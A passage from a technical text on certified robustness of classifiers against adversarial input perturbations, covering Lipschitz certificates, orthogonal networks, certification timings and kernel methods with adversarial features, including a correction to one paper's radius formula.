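This is the Lagrangian bound with a penalty on the norm, evaluated at λ = K. No perturbation can then increase d by more than the penalty subtracts, so the maximum is at δ = 0 and can be found without a search. Training can use the bound d(0) + Kε directly, without running an attack or adding variables for each data point.

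The certificate is conservative because K is the steepest slope anywhere. In the two-neuron example, suppose the full score difference is g(δ) − ¾ and the data point lies at −½, where the margin is ¾. The slopes of g are 0, 2 and −1, so K = 2 and the certified radius is 0.375. The true radius is 0.875, because the function is flat for more than half of that distance.

Computing K exactly is hard for large networks, so the usual shortcut is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of the layers. The two hidden neurons have input weights (1, 1), with a Euclidean length of √2, and output weights (2, −3), with length √13. The product is about 5.1, which reduces the certified radius to 0.15. This estimate does not account for the two neurons partly cancelling each other. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes it as typically too pessimistic for practical use.

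Lipschitz-constrained networks reduce this loss. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the product of these constants is also at most 1. Many designs use orthogonal matrices, which preserve Euclidean lengths, so the signal does not fade from layer to layer. Recent work has made such networks much larger. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) combines orthogonal matrices with shifts of the image and uses a variant of the absolute value as the activation. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained models with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet and report certified accuracy up to 8 percent higher than that of earlier Lipschitz models at a radius of 1.

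These models are usually designed for one norm. Converting a Euclidean certificate to the maximum norm shrinks the certified radius by a factor of √d, as it does for smoothing, and networks built for the maximum norm have been hard to train. When Pfrommer and colleagues tried one on cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, it did not do significantly better than random guessing.

They also measured how long certification takes. The table gives average seconds per input.

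| Method | MNIST, 3 or 8 | Malware images | CIFAR-10, cat or dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-convex network | 0.0016 | 0.0030 | 0.0018 |
| Orthogonal layers | 0.0005 | not run | 0.044 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 2.2 | 112 | 5.8 |
| α,β-CROWN, one radius at a time | 6.1 | 6.1 | 9.1 |

Each method certified its own model, and α,β-CROWN ran on a smaller network to keep the time manageable. The times therefore do not show which method would certify a given network fastest.

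### Perturbing kernel features instead of inputs

The robust formula for linear regression carries over to kernel methods if the attacker perturbs the features, by at most r, instead of the input. In *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, the worst-case squared error is therefore

(|y − f(x)| + r‖f‖)²,

where f(x) is the prediction and ‖f‖ is the length of the weight vector in feature space. Training then consists of a series of weighted kernel ridge regressions. Training against input perturbations would also be convex in f, but its inner maximization is non-concave and generally intractable.

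For the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), a feature radius of r covers only input perturbations with

‖δ‖ ≤ √( (1/γ)·log(2/(2 − r²)) ).

The paper's formula has r where it should have r², apparently because the proof treats the squared distance in feature space as the distance. With γ = ½ and r = 0.1, the printed formula gives a radius of 0.32, but the correct value is 0.10. The general theorem is unaffected, but anyone relying on the printed radius would think the model was protected against perturbations about three times as large as the correct radius allows.

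Even within the covered radius, the bound can be loose. For example, the function f(x) = exp(−‖x‖²/2) has a weight vector of length 1 and equals 1 at x = 0. For r = 1, a feature attack at x = 0 can lower the prediction to 0, but every input whose features lie within distance 1 of the features of x = 0 has f(x) ≥ ½.

Training on features can still help against input attacks. On a dataset for predicting abalone age, a model trained with r = 0.01 explained 56 percent of the variance without an attack and 18 percent under a maximum-norm attack of size 0.1. Models trained directly on perturbed inputs explained 57 percent without an attack, but did worse than a constant prediction under the same attack. One suggested explanation is that the feature problem is easier to optimize. The robustness results were measured with specific attacks, so they don't guarantee performance in the worst case.

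Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, say that feature-space bounds are often too conservative, and consider input perturbations instead. They use a first-order penalty on the gradient at the training points, which does not provide a robustness certificate. The training problem is convex for two classes but non-convex for more than two.

Yadav and colleagues' kernel models held up well under attack even without adversarial training. On KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters, kernel logistic regression kept 73.4 percent accuracy at a maximum-norm radius of 40/255, compared with 28.0 percent for an adversarially trained convolutional network. On unperturbed images, kernel logistic regression was less accurate than almost all the other models. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks, which were developed for neural networks,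 may overestimate the robustness of kernel models, but they consider this unlikely.
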